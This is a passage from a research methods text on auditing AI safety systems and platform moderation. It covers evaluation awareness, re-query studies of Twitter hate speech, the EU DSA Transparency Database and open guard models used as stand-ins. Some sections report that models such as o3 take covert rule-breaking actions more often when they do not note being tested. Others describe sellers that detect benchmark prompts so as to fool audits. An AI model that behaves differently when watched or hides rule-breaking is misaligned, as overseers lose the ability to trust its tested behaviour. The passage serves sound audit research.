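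In AI Watchman's data, GPT-4.1 refused to repeat the Wikipedia page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China and gave the page's extraordinary length as one reason, but Dai and colleagues found more than 380 cases in which the same model had repeated a longer page. Researchers should therefore check a model's explanations before using them to sort refusals by cause. The contradiction doesn't show that OpenAI was hiding anything, because a model's explanation for a refusal needn't match the cause.

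In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Augustin Godinot, Le Merrer, Trédan and colleagues asked whether choosing test inputs cleverly could protect an audit from manipulation. In their setup, an auditor wants to estimate a property of a system across all inputs, such as the difference in approval rates between two groups. The owner must keep the answers the system gave during the audit but can change the system's behaviour on every other input.

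A few well-chosen inputs can be enough to audit a very simple system. If a lender approves everyone above a certain income, an auditor can find the threshold in a few queries, and the lender can't then change its other decisions without contradicting an earlier answer. A highly flexible model can keep the answers it gave the auditor and behave almost any way on other inputs. Godinot and colleagues proved that if a model can fit any data, no method of choosing inputs is better than random sampling. They also found in experiments that more flexible models were harder to audit robustly.

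Modern AI models are very flexible, so researchers who suspect manipulation shouldn't rely on a few clever prompts. But randomly sampled prompts help only if the owner can't recognise them as a test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers sellers that detect benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic. This is straightforward when checking which model a seller uses, but much harder when the test requires harmful prompts, because those are unusual.

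Another defence is to compare the answers a system gives through two different routes. Jade Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer, Trédan and Benoît Rottembourg analysed this approach in *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*. A platform may give regulators a special interface and manipulate its answers, but the regulators can also collect what ordinary users see. If the two sets of answers differ more than technical differences would explain, the regulators have reason to suspect manipulation. To judge this, they need to know how closely the two should normally agree.

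#### Models that identify tests

AI models can now sometimes recognise a test themselves, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) collects evidence that this changes behaviour. In an experiment with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of the model o3 and measured how often it took covert actions, meaning that it secretly broke rules or hid information. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being in a test. In a separate comparison, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is good evidence that the reasoning affected the behaviour.

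Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to detect that it recognises a test. Anthropic examined the internal activations of its model Mythos Preview and found signs of this awareness in 6.5% of cases, although the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the associated activations, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box test. This is a sensible precaution, but the evidence doesn't show that the effect is always large. If a model recognises 6.5% of tests and behaves perfectly in all of them, its true failure rate can be at most 6.5 percentage points higher than the measured one. This difference matters little if the measured rate is 40%, but a system with a measured rate of 1% could have a true rate as high as 7.5%. The model may also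 recognise more than 6.5% of tests, because the methods for detecting awareness are imperfect. Apollo Research sells evaluations and has an interest in better access, though its argument doesn't depend on that.

These experiments also measured deception and rule-breaking by AI agents, which may not resemble the refusal of harmful requests. A model that identifies a test might refuse more often in order to appear safe, or less often because it concludes that nobody will use the answer. Small guard models probably don't reason about tests, but they can still perform better on familiar prompts.

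Evaluators who work inside companies may be able to edit a model's reasoning or suppress its activations, if their agreement covers it. Outside researchers with black-box access can't, but they can write two versions of each request, one that resembles a typical benchmark question and one with the details and untidiness of a real message. They should have people confirm that both versions ask for the same thing, then compare the refusal rates. If the system refuses the benchmark version more often, the headline rate from a conventional test is probably too optimistic. Equal rates don't rule out a problem, because the system may have recognised both versions as tests.

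## Measuring enforcement from public records and disappearing content

Researchers can study posts that ordinary users wrote instead of sending recognisable test inputs. They can save posts soon after publication and check later which ones have disappeared, or read the enforcement records that platforms publish. Both approaches rely on public posts or records, so they mostly suit social platforms.

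### How a re-query study works

A *re-query study* saves posts and requests them again later. It has four steps:

1. Collect posts within minutes of publication, either all of them or a random sample. A search for slurs would miss hateful posts that contain none.
2. Have people label the saved copies according to the platform's policy, as in a live test.
3. Request every post again after a fixed time, and record any reason the platform gives for its absence.
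4. Calculate the share that has disappeared, separately for harmful and harmless posts.

The study can't count posts that the platform blocks before anyone saves them. Suppose a platform blocks half of all hateful posts in the first few minutes and later removes 20% of the rest. It has caught 60% of them, but the study will report 20%. In general, if the platform catches a share $c$ before collection and a share $r$ of the remainder afterwards, it catches $c + (1-c)r$ in total, and the study measures only $r$.

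The result also depends on how long researchers wait before checking whether posts are still up. A short wait misses slow enforcement, while a long one counts more posts that users deleted themselves. Checking on several dates takes little extra work and shows when the posts disappeared.

### Why a missing post is ambiguous

A post deleted by its author looks much like one removed by the platform. A post also disappears if the author closes the account or makes it private, or if the platform suspends the account.

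Suspensions are clearer evidence of enforcement, because only the platform can suspend an account. If the platform's interface identifies suspended accounts, researchers can count the posts lost to suspensions as a lower bound on enforcement. Adding the individually deleted posts gives an upper bound. But the platform may have suspended an account for something unrelated to the post in the study, such as spam.

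Researchers therefore need a comparison group of harmless posts, which also disappear for all these reasons. If hateful posts disappear no more often than harmless ones, the platform probably isn't removing many posts for being hateful. This reasoning assumes that users delete both kinds of post equally often. If people regret hateful posts and delete more of them, the comparison will overstate enforcement.

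### Hateful tweets after five months

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) applied this method to tweets from September 2022, about a month before Elon Musk bought Twitter. They started from an existing archive of all 375 million public tweets and retweets from one 24-hour period that month, each collected about ten minutes after it was posted. They drew samples totalling 540,000 original tweets, covering eight languages and four countries. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet according to Twitter's hateful conduct policy at the time.

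The main removal rates come from the random language samples, not from the samples that deliberately favoured tweets with many early reactions. The random samples contain 240,000 tweets, 706 of them hateful. When the researchers checked again in February 2023, five months after publication, 144 of the 706 had disappeared (20.4%, Wilson interval 17.6% to 23.5%). Suspensions accounted for 61 (8.6% of the 706). The other 83 had been deleted by either Twitter or the tweet's author, and Twitter's interface didn't show who had deleted each one.

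Harmless tweets disappeared almost as often. After adjusting for language and a few features of the tweets, Tonneau and colleagues estimated that being hateful raised a tweet's chance of disappearing by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 5.6. About 17.8% of the hateful tweets would therefore have disappeared even if they had been harmless. If removals for hate happen independently of other disappearances, the share that Twitter removed because of hate is

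$$e = \frac{r_h - r_0}{1 - r_0} = \frac{0.204 - 0.178}{1 - 0.178} \approx 3\%$$

where $r_h$ is the share of hateful tweets that disappeared and $r_0$ the share that would have disappeared anyway. This is a rough figure, and the data are also compatible with zero. But someone who took the 20.4% as Twitter's enforcement rate against hate would probably overstate it several times over.

Twitter suspended 8.4% of the accounts that had posted a hateful tweet in the sample and a similar share, 8.2%, of the others. Many suspensions had causes outside the sample. Among suspended accounts whose sampled tweet was neutral, about 23% of their other tweets that day looked like scams, compared with 0.2% for similar accounts that Twitter hadn't suspended.

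Some evidence suggests that hateful content affected enforcement. In the samples from the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya, hateful tweets disappeared 5.5 percentage points more often than others after adjustment, but the difference fell to 1.3 points and was no longer statistically significant when India was excluded. In a separate comparison of accounts with similar activity, those with a hateful tweet had about 1.7 times the odds of suspension, and those with a tweet containing a scam or adult content had about 4.6 times the odds.

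### The comparison with scams and adult content

The annotators also labelled scams and adult content in some of the samples, which lets researchers check whether Twitter could act when it wanted to. Across the eight languages, 56.5% of scams and 50.0% of adult tweets had disappeared. After adjusting for other differences, Tonneau and colleagues found that scams disappeared 29 percentage points more often than neutral tweets, and adult content 17 points more often. The difference between hateful and neutral tweets was close to zero.

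The paper also gives counts for each language, and grouping them shows that the two comparisons are not equally strong.

| Content | Tweets | Gone, all eight languages | Gone, Arabic and Turkish | Gone, other six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 706 | 20.4% | 22.9% | 19.2% |
| Adult | 1,269 | 50.0% | 69.0% | 24.3% |
| Scam | 147 | 56.5% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

Most of the missing adult tweets were in Arabic or Turkish. In the other six languages, adult content disappeared only slightly more often than hateful content, and in the four country samples it disappeared about equally often (14.7% versus 15.2%). Twitter suspended 27% of all Arabic-language accounts in the sample, so it may have been removing spam networks there that happened to post adult material.

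The contrast with scams is more consistent and also appears in the country samples. But there were few scams, and annotators often disagreed about what counted as one. The adjusted difference of 29 points falls to 16 if all three annotators must agree, and to 10 if one is enough. It remains well above the difference for hate in every version, so Twitter seems to have acted against scams much more than against hate. It did so mostly by suspending accounts, which may be easier when an account only posts scams.

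Tonneau and colleagues also looked for signs that Twitter prioritised the worst cases. Violent hate, such as calls to kill members of a group, disappeared at almost the same rate as other hate (20.0%), but with only 60 violent tweets, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more. Hateful tweets with more early engagement did not disappear more often and, if anything, disappeared slightly less often.

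### What a single check can't show

The tweets were posted before Twitter's sale, but the check came about four months after it. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the results mostly to the old moderation team, because platforms tend to act within weeks and the team stayed in place for about a month after the tweets appeared. They also looked for accounts that the new owners had reinstated and found only 31 in their data, none with a hateful tweet in the sample. The argument is reasonable, but a single check can't date the removals. A second check in late October 2022 would have settled the question. The results are also weak evidence of how X moderates content today.

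The researchers also couldn't see moderation in the first ten minutes. To check whether there could have been much of it, they searched the full archive for nine explicit phrases, such as calls to kill all Jews. Of the 90 matches, five were genuine violent hate. Twitter therefore didn't block all such tweets immediately, but the search doesn't show how many it did block.

Twitter could also have left hateful tweets up and shown them to fewer people. The researchers had no view counts, so they compared engagement ten minutes after publication and found no sign that violent hate received less. This check would miss any reduction in visibility that started later.

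The study covers only text from a single day. Tonneau and colleagues cite two other estimates that suggest the day wasn't unusual. An earlier study found that 3.6% of hateful English tweets had disappeared after a month in 2020, and leaked documents put Facebook's removal rate at about 5% in 2021. These estimates used different methods and shorter or unknown waiting times, so they support the claim that enforcement was low but not any particular rate. The researchers attribute the low enforcement more to staffing than to technology, based on a simulation of human review.

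### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report their reasons for removing posts to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. Each entry is a *statement of reasons*, a copy of the explanation the platform sent to the post's author, without personal data.

Suppose a user posts an image advertising a fake investment scheme on 3 March, and the platform removes it on 5 March. According to the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical guide for platforms, the statement would include:

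- the restriction (removal, in this case) and the date it took effect;
- the ground, which is either that the post was illegal or that it broke the platform's terms;
- a category, such as "scams and/or fraud", and the type of content;
- the date of the original post;
- whether software detected the post, and how far software made the decision;
- a short description of the facts behind the decision.

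If a platform removed an advertisement, its statement of reasons in the DSA Transparency Database wouldn't include the advertisement itself, so nobody could check from the database whether the removal was correct. The European Commission's *General FAQ* refers researchers who want to see moderated content to the data access route under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act.

Anyone can search the database or download daily files, and the Commission provides free software for analysing them. Statements drop out of the search after 180 days, and the daily files go offline after 540 days. Researchers who plan to study several years of statements should therefore save the files as they appear.

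### How platforms fill in the database

In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) analysed all 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. Platforms mostly left optional fields empty. None of the eight gave the language of the content, although they probably all record it. YouTube added a keyword to about 83% of its statements, but the keyword was always "other".

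Trujillo and colleagues also compared the statements with the same companies' separate transparency reports. The two sources cover periods that overlap only partly, if at all, but some of the differences between them are too large for that to explain.

| Platform | Automation in its own report | Automation in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 94% of removals of unpaid content were automatic | No decision was fully automated |
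| TikTok | 45% of removals, excluding advertisements, were automatic | 95% |
| X | 37% of actions on content and 74% of actions on accounts were automatic | None |

Facebook's mismatch may be a matter of definition, because the company marked nearly all of its decisions as partially automated. X's data are harder to explain. X's own report listed about two million moderation actions over 54 days, but the company submitted only 466,000 statements in 100 days. It labeled the content in 99.8% of them as synthetic media, a category meant for material such as AI-generated images. X also stated that it had acted on every item the day it appeared, without automation. Trujillo and colleagues consider this very implausible, and the values look more like default settings than descriptions of what happened.

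Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, examined 1.58 billion statements from the eight months around the 2024 European Parliament elections and found that the problems seen at launch persisted. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, analysed 3.52 billion statements from 20 months and also doubt the consistency and reliability of the reporting. They argue that the database's design would prevent it from meeting its goals even before anyone analysed the data.

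Part of the design problem is that the database's categories overlap. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 99.8% of statements give a breach of the platform's own terms, not of the law, as the ground. One category is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", and its subcategories include nudity and goods that the platform doesn't allow, but other categories cover much of the same material. Two platforms could therefore remove identical posts and file them under different categories without either making a mistake.

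Ranucci and colleagues also used an AI model to sort the platforms' written rules into the database's categories. It assigned rules to this catch-all category more often than to any other. A human annotator often disagreed with the model's assignments, so the overlap in the official list is better evidence. Either way, a researcher who counts only the statements labelled "scams and/or fraud" may miss many scam removals.

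### What the statements leave out

A statement gives the dates of the post and the restriction, but not when the platform first detected the post or received a report about it. If a scam stayed up for ten days, the platform may have found it on the first day and left it in a queue for nine, or found it on the tenth and removed it at once. More reviewers would shorten the delay in the first case, but the second would require better detection. Researchers can model these takedown delays, but they can't tell the two causes apart from the dates alone.

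The recorded date of a post is ambiguous because, when a platform acts against an account, it may enter the day the user registered instead. If the platform suspends a ten-year-old account for a scam posted this morning, its response can appear to have taken ten years. Trujillo and colleagues found that 71% of Pinterest's decisions came more than 30 days after the recorded date, but they couldn't tell how much of this was due to slow moderation.

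The records also don't show how many people saw the content, so a scam seen by three people produces the same kind of record as one seen by three million. A platform could raise its removal count by deleting thousands of old posts that nobody reads, while a few popular scams stay up for days.

The database's largest omission is content the platform never acted on. If the classifiers miss a post and no user reports it, the platform files no statement, so researchers can't tell from the database how much harmful content remains.

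### Why removals alone can't give a miss rate

Calculating a miss rate requires the total number of harmful posts, but removal records cover only the ones the platform caught. The invented example below assumes every removal was correct. In practice, outsiders would see only the "Removed" column.

| | Scams posted | Removed | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
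| Platform B | 90,000 | 9,000 | 81,000 | 90% |
| Platform A, a year later | 24,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 50% |

Platforms A and B remove the same number of scams, although A catches nearly all of the scams it hosts and B hardly any. A year later, A can announce that it removes a third more scams, even though its miss rate has risen from 10% to 50%.

The same problem affects real comparisons. In the first 100 days of the database, TikTok submitted about 180 times as many statements per logged-in user as X. TikTok may have had more violating posts, enforced its rules more thoroughly or reported its decisions more completely. Tessa and colleagues found no significant change in reported enforcement around the 2024 elections, but platforms may have made changes that the database didn't capture. Twitter's report for the second half of 2021 presented hate speech as one of the categories it acted on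 most, yet Tonneau and colleagues found that hateful tweets from the following year disappeared hardly more often than harmless ones.

Data on appeals help a little with measuring the opposite error, wrongful removals. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes how Meta's actions against nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled to 66.6 million in one quarter of late 2024. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled, so some of the extra removals were probably wrong. Researchers can't calculate precision from these figures because many people whose posts are removed never appeal.

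Companies could answer these questions by having people check random samples of removed and remaining posts. Davy, who used to work on safety data at the design company Canva, reports that companies use such measurements internally but rarely publish them. The EU has standardised the format of platforms' transparency reports, and the first such reports appeared in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. This makes the published counts easier to compare but doesn't supply the missing ones.

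Outsiders can sometimes estimate how many violations a platform missed by sampling posts that are still up. Suppose a platform reports 9,000 scam removals for a month, all of them correct, and a million posts from that month remain online. A researcher labels 5,000 of these at random and finds 25 scams, or 0.5%. That implies about 5,000 missed scams and a miss rate of 5,000 out of 14,000, or 36%. The Wilson interval for the 25 scams gives a miss rate between 27% and 45%.

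For this estimate to be reliable, the removals and the sample must cover the same countries, dates and types of content, and use the same definition of a scam. This is hard to ensure because the database covers only moderation in the EU and platforms can file scam removals under the catch-all category. If the platform had removed another 6,000 scams under that category, the true miss rate would be 25%. Wrongful removals would raise the true rate. If only 6,000 of the original 9,000 removals were really scams and the platform had removed no other scams, the miss rate would be 45%.

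## Using open models in place of the closed safety system

Public records omit whatever a safety system failed to catch, and live tests are limited by account bans and rate limits. Researchers who use open models as a stand-in avoid both problems. They can run the stand-in on a million posts, change one component at a time and read every intermediate score. But their results describe the stand-in, so they also need evidence of how closely it resembles the deployed system.

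Using open models as a stand-in for a closed safety system takes five steps: listing the known parts of the closed system, choosing an open counterpart for each, matching the policy and thresholds, measuring fidelity, and stating which way the stand-in probably errs. *Fidelity* is how often the stand-in and the closed system make the same decision on the same inputs.

### Choose a counterpart for each known part

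The list of parts comes from the company's publications, such as system cards, transparency reports and policy pages. The table below lists the parts of the chat service that OpenAI describes in its system card for Astra.

| Known part | Possible stand-in | What the stand-in lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | An open chat model with safety training | OpenAI's training data |
| Topical classifier and safety reasoner | An open guard model | OpenAI's taxonomy of threats and its thresholds |
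| Activation classifiers | A classifier trained on an open model's activations | The closed model's activations |
| Account measures | A rule that the researcher writes, such as a ban after ten blocks | The real thresholds |
| Human review | Simulated reviewers, or people who apply the public policy | Internal guidelines |

Researchers can choose from many open guard models. *UniGuard* (2026) uses Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 as baselines for ordinary prompts and replies, AgentDoG for the actions of AI agents, and PolicyGuard and DynaGuard for violations of a written policy. OpenAI presented its open guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, as a version of the approach behind its internal safety reasoner, so it is an obvious candidate to stand in for that reasoner. In 2025 the research organisation FAR.AI built a whole layered safeguard pipeline from open components, because companies describe such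 pipelines but don't release them.

Leaving a component out of the stand-in has predictable effects. For example, a stand-in without account bans overstates the chance that someone who tries a hundred times will succeed, but the omission makes no difference for someone who tries once.

### Match the policy and the thresholds

An open model that enforces different rules from the closed system it replaces will disagree with that system even if each applies its own rules perfectly. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models varying amounts of the written policy of the social media platform Bluesky and had them moderate real posts. With only short descriptions of the labels, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share they flagged.

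Bluesky doesn't publish the rules that its human reviewers follow, so Majumdar and colleagues instead used the rules of Hive, the company whose software assigns some of Bluesky's labels automatically. Other researchers can look for a similar substitute in the documentation of a platform's suppliers.

A specialised guard model isn't always the best choice. On random Bluesky posts, Llama Guard scored 0.14 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of harmful posts caught. The general-purpose model Meta built it from scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the full Bluesky policy didn't close the gap, so it probably kept applying the hazard categories it learned in training.

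The researcher also has to convert the stand-in's output into the kinds of decisions the deployed system makes. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, and counting it as a block can change the results considerably. If a guard model returns a score, the researcher can run both systems on the same inputs and choose the threshold at which the guard model blocks the same share as the deployed system. They should then measure fidelity on other inputs, because a threshold looks better on the inputs used to choose it. Matching block rates doesn't guarantee high fidelity, since two systems that each block 10% of inputs may block entirely different ones and so agree on only 80% of inputs.

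### Measure fidelity on the inputs that matter

If the service's terms allow it, researchers can measure how closely an open model matches the closed system by sending a few hundred inputs to both and comparing the results. They can also run the open model on inputs for which the closed system's decision is already public. Bluesky is convenient for this because it publishes its moderation labels.

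In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI models, three of them open, Bluesky's one-sentence definitions of rudeness, intolerance and threats. The models' decisions matched Bluesky's on 84% to 98% of posts, depending on the model and the category. For rudeness, GPT-5 matched on 85% of posts, which is close to the best anyone could expect, because Bluesky and two human annotators agreed with each other on only 83% to 92%.

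The sample was very different from ordinary traffic. For rudeness, it contained 520 posts that Bluesky had labelled rude and 786 random posts without a label. A stand-in that never flagged anything would have matched Bluesky on 60% of them. The researchers had started from 4.3 million English text posts, of which Bluesky had labelled 26 as rude. On those posts, the same stand-in would have matched Bluesky more than 99.99% of the time.

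The figures for GPT-5 also partly reflect Microsoft's content filter. Chou and colleagues used GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure, where the filter blocked 136 posts in the rudeness test, and they counted those blocks as flags by GPT-5. *ChannelGuard* (2026), a study of defences for teams of AI agents, describes its results by whether a provider's filter was present rather than by whether the model was open. Researchers should make the same distinction when they choose a stand-in, since a hosted model may have a filter that the downloaded version lacks.

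Majumdar and colleagues tested four sets of about 1,000 Bluesky posts each. Readers can use their published results to roughly calculate the fidelity of Google's open model Gemma 4 with the full policy.

| Posts | Flagged by Bluesky | Flagged by Gemma 4 | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.6% | About 4% | 95–96% |
| Labelled by Bluesky | 100% | About 93% | About 93% |
| Unlabelled, but similar to labelled ones | 0% | About 41% | About 59% |
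| From verified organisations | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The same stand-in's fidelity ranges from 59% to 100%, depending on the posts. It is lowest on borderline posts, which are often the ones a researcher cares about. A single fidelity figure therefore means little without a description of the inputs, and researchers should report fidelity separately for items the deployed system blocked and items it allowed.

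Even when an open model closely matches the closed system, both may be wrong. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) notes that agreement among AI models that grade replies can't establish which labels are correct. An open model can also be a poor stand-in because it is more accurate than the closed system. According to the human annotators, Gemma 4 caught 67% of the unsafe posts in the random sample, while Bluesky caught 12%. (Bluesky's figure may be too low. If all of its flags were correct, as the researchers report, a flag rate of 0.6% would mean that it caught about 22%.) Using Gemma 4 to estimate how much harmful content Bluesky catches would therefore overstate the amount at least threefold.

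Running several open models as stand-ins shows how much the result depends on the choice of model. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), the guard models Llama Guard and WildGuard agreed fairly well (kappa 0.66), but the other pairs of AI safety judges reached only 0.47 and 0.48. If three stand-ins give miss rates of 10%, 25% and 40%, the researcher should report all three. Even if the rates are similar, the deployed system's rate may differ from all of them.

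### What fidelity implies for the block rate

Fidelity limits how far apart two systems' block rates can be on the same items. Let $s$ be the share of items that only the stand-in blocks, $d$ the share that only the deployed system blocks, and $c$ the share that both block. The stand-in's block rate is $b_S = c + s$ and the deployed system's is $b_D = c + d$, so

$$|b_S - b_D| = |s - d| \le s + d = 1 - a$$

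where $a$ is the fidelity. The block rates can therefore differ by at most the disagreement rate.

Suppose an open model blocks 70% of a set of harmful prompts and makes the same decision as the deployed system on 85% of them. The deployed system's block rate must then be between 55% and 85%. It is 55% if only the open model blocked the remaining 15% of prompts, and 85% if only the deployed system blocked them.

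A researcher who can send every prompt to the deployed system doesn't need this calculation. It helps when they can send only a few hundred prompts but have run the stand-in on many more, or when another team has published only an agreement figure. The agreement figure has its own sampling error. If it comes from 200 randomly chosen prompts, the Wilson interval for 85% agreement runs from 79% to 89%, and the range for the block rate widens to 49%–91%.

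Researchers who have the individual decisions can do better, because they know the direction of each disagreement. Suppose that the stand-in alone blocked 24 of the 200 prompts (12%) and the deployed system alone blocked 6 (3%). The best estimate of the deployed block rate is then $70 - 12 + 3 = 61\%$. If the full set is large enough for its sampling error to be negligible, the 95% margin of error is

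$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s + d - (s-d)^2}{n}}$$

or about 5.2 percentage points. Using only the deployed system's answers to the 200 prompts would give a margin of 6.8 points. The stand-in has made 200 queries as informative as about 335. With a fidelity of 95%, the margin would fall to about 3 points.

The bound applies only to the kind of items on which the researcher measured fidelity. Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 900 harmless inputs, and the two systems agree on 95% of them. All 50 disagreements could involve harmful inputs, so the systems' miss rates could differ by up to 50 percentage points. On random Bluesky posts, 95% fidelity means the flag rates could differ by up to five points, and that bound is useless when the deployed system flags fewer than one post in a hundred.

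### Predicting a guard model's errors

When privacy terms forbid reading customers' messages, an operator can see how many messages a guard model blocked but can't check whether those decisions were correct. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) of Microsoft investigated whether a second model could identify the wrong decisions. They used three open guard models as stand-ins for closed ones.

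The experiment worked as follows:

1. Run a guard model on 13 public datasets whose items already have labels, and record which of its decisions are wrong.
2. Set one dataset aside to represent traffic that nobody can read.
3. Choose ten decisions from the other datasets, and show them to GPT-5.4 as examples of correct and incorrect ones.
4. Give GPT-5.4 each item in the reserved dataset together with the guard's decision, and ask whether the decision is correct.
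5. Repeat this with each of the other datasets in reserve.

Someone who assumed that every decision the guard made was correct would be right as often as the guard is. The gain in the table is the improvement over that assumption, for the best of three versions of the prompt.

| Guard model | Accuracy of the guard | Accuracy of the predictions | Gain in points | Datasets with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
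| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 26 | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 11 | 6 of 13 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 83% | 14 | 9 of 13 |

The method did not improve Granite Guardian's performance on two datasets. One was llmail, which contains adversarial emails from a prompt injection contest. The other was openorca, a collection of harmless requests on which the guard probably made too few errors to leave much room for improvement. Qwen3Guard gained 11 points on average, but the best prompt helped on fewer than half of the datasets.

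These gains depend on how weak the guards are. If GPT-5.4 judges that a guard's "safe" verdict is wrong, it has in effect classified the item as harmful. Predicting the guard's errors with 84% accuracy is therefore equivalent to classifying the items with 84% accuracy, and the gain measures how much more accurately GPT-5.4 classifies them than the guard does. A company whose guard already performed as well as GPT-5.4 would gain little or nothing. Faulkner and colleagues found that gains generally shrank as guards improved, and they list the use of proxies as a limitation. They didn't compare the three guards with a closed one. If commercial guards are more accurate than these small open models, as seems likely, their gains would be smaller than the published ones.

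The method also can't estimate the miss rate for unreadable traffic. Some of the smaller models the researchers tested give a probability that each decision is correct, but even the best of these probabilities were off by about 20 percentage points on average. They are more useful for ranking decisions. The researchers could accept the 24% to 36% of a guard's decisions with the highest probabilities, with an error rate of at most 10%, and send the rest to a stronger check.

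Stricter privacy terms prohibit even a model from reading the text, so Faulkner and colleagues tried using a noisy numerical representation of each message instead. Changes in accuracy ranged from a 0.5-point loss to a 3.1-point gain, so most of the benefit disappeared.

### Replacing Twitter's classifiers and reviewers

Tonneau and colleagues, whose re-query study found that Twitter removed few tweets for being hateful, also examined whether Twitter could have removed more. They couldn't use Twitter's classifiers or observe its reviewers, so they used public classifiers and simulated the reviewers.

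The researchers first tested moderation without human reviewers. For each language, they ran Google's Perspective and up to five popular open classifiers on tweets that people had labelled. Perspective performed best in all eight languages, but no threshold caught most hateful tweets without also catching many that weren't hateful. GPT-5.1 had the same problem. Among the highest-scoring tweets, the most common false alarms were offensive but not hateful, such as insults that didn't target a protected group.

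The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Reviewers would still have a lot to read, because only about 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, so roughly one in every 22 tweets in that top 3.2% would be hateful.

#### How the simulated review works

The simulation starts with the number of tweets that reviewers can read in a day. With $M$ reviewers who each read $r$ tweets an hour for $h$ hours, and $k$ reviewers per tweet, the capacity is

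$$N = \frac{M \cdot r \cdot h}{k}$$

Tonneau and colleagues assumed that each reviewer checks 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that three reviewers check each tweet, so each additional reviewer allows about 267 more tweets to be reviewed a day. They took the number of reviewers from X's report for autumn 2023, the earliest with figures by language, and assigned 31% of them to hate speech because hate speech made up that share of manual decisions in 2024.

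Reviewers read the tweets in order of priority. A tweet's priority depends on the classifier's score $p$, which runs from 0 to 1, and on the number $n$ of likes, replies and shares it received in its first ten minutes:

$$\text{priority} = p \log(1 + n)$$ A tweet with a score of 0.5 and 20 interactions gets 1.52 (with natural logarithms) and comes before one with a score of 0.9 and two interactions, which gets 0.99. A tweet with no interactions gets zero, however hateful it is. This applies to two-thirds of hateful tweets.

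The simulation then calculates the share of early engagement with hateful tweets that went to the ones reviewers reach. Tonneau and colleagues treat this as the share of exposure that moderation would prevent. With the reported number of staff, it averaged 24.5% across the six languages with staffing figures. The share was substantial for English, French and German, but almost zero for Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

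#### Which way the simulation errs

Tonneau and colleagues call their assumptions about human review conservative, meaning that platforms could achieve the same results with fewer people. Some are, but others make moderation look more effective than it would be.

| Assumption | Probable effect on the 24.5% |
|---|---|
| The classifiers see only text, while Twitter could also use images, account history and user reports | Too low |
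| Three people review each tweet, though one often decides in practice | Too low |
| Staff numbers date from 2023, after large job cuts | Too low |
| Every hateful tweet that reviewers reach is successfully moderated | Too high |
| Reviewers reach a tweet before it gets further exposure | Too high |
| Early engagement both ranks the tweets and measures exposure | Too high |

Under the last assumption, the simulation uses a tweet's interactions in its first ten minutes to represent later exposure, which moderation could still prevent. The early interactions have already happened by the time anyone can count them. If some tweets attract attention only after an hour, the ranking will miss them and the simulation won't record the loss.

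Since the errors go in both directions, 24.5% could be too high or too low. The number of reviewers per tweet has an especially large effect. Preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would take 21,665 reviewer positions with three reviewers per tweet, but 7,222 with one. If each reviewer also worked twice as fast, 3,611 would be enough.

The conclusion about costs is more robust. Even with three slow reviewers per tweet, preventing 80% of exposure to hate in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, compared with a maximum fine of 10% of revenue under the UK's Online Safety Act. For all eight languages, the cost rises to 7.9%, and the margin of error includes values above 10%. These figures cover wages but not management, training or software.

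The simulation suggests that a platform could greatly reduce exposure with public classifiers and more staff, which partly supports the team's view that staffing matters more than technology. But with better classifiers, the platform would need fewer staff. A large reduction took roughly 1,000 reviewers for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic, partly because there are more Arabic tweets and partly because the classifier works less well on them.

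Other researchers can rerun the simulation because the team published the classifiers' scores. But they won't be able to score new tweets in the same way after 31 December 2026, when Perspective API closes, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. If the stand-in is a model with downloadable weights, researchers can keep a copy and continue to run it.

### Comparing an internal system with a public one

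Companies can test whether a finding about their own system also holds for a public stand-in. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and Goodfire, did this in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, a study of whether a chat service should filter the user's prompt, the model's response or both.

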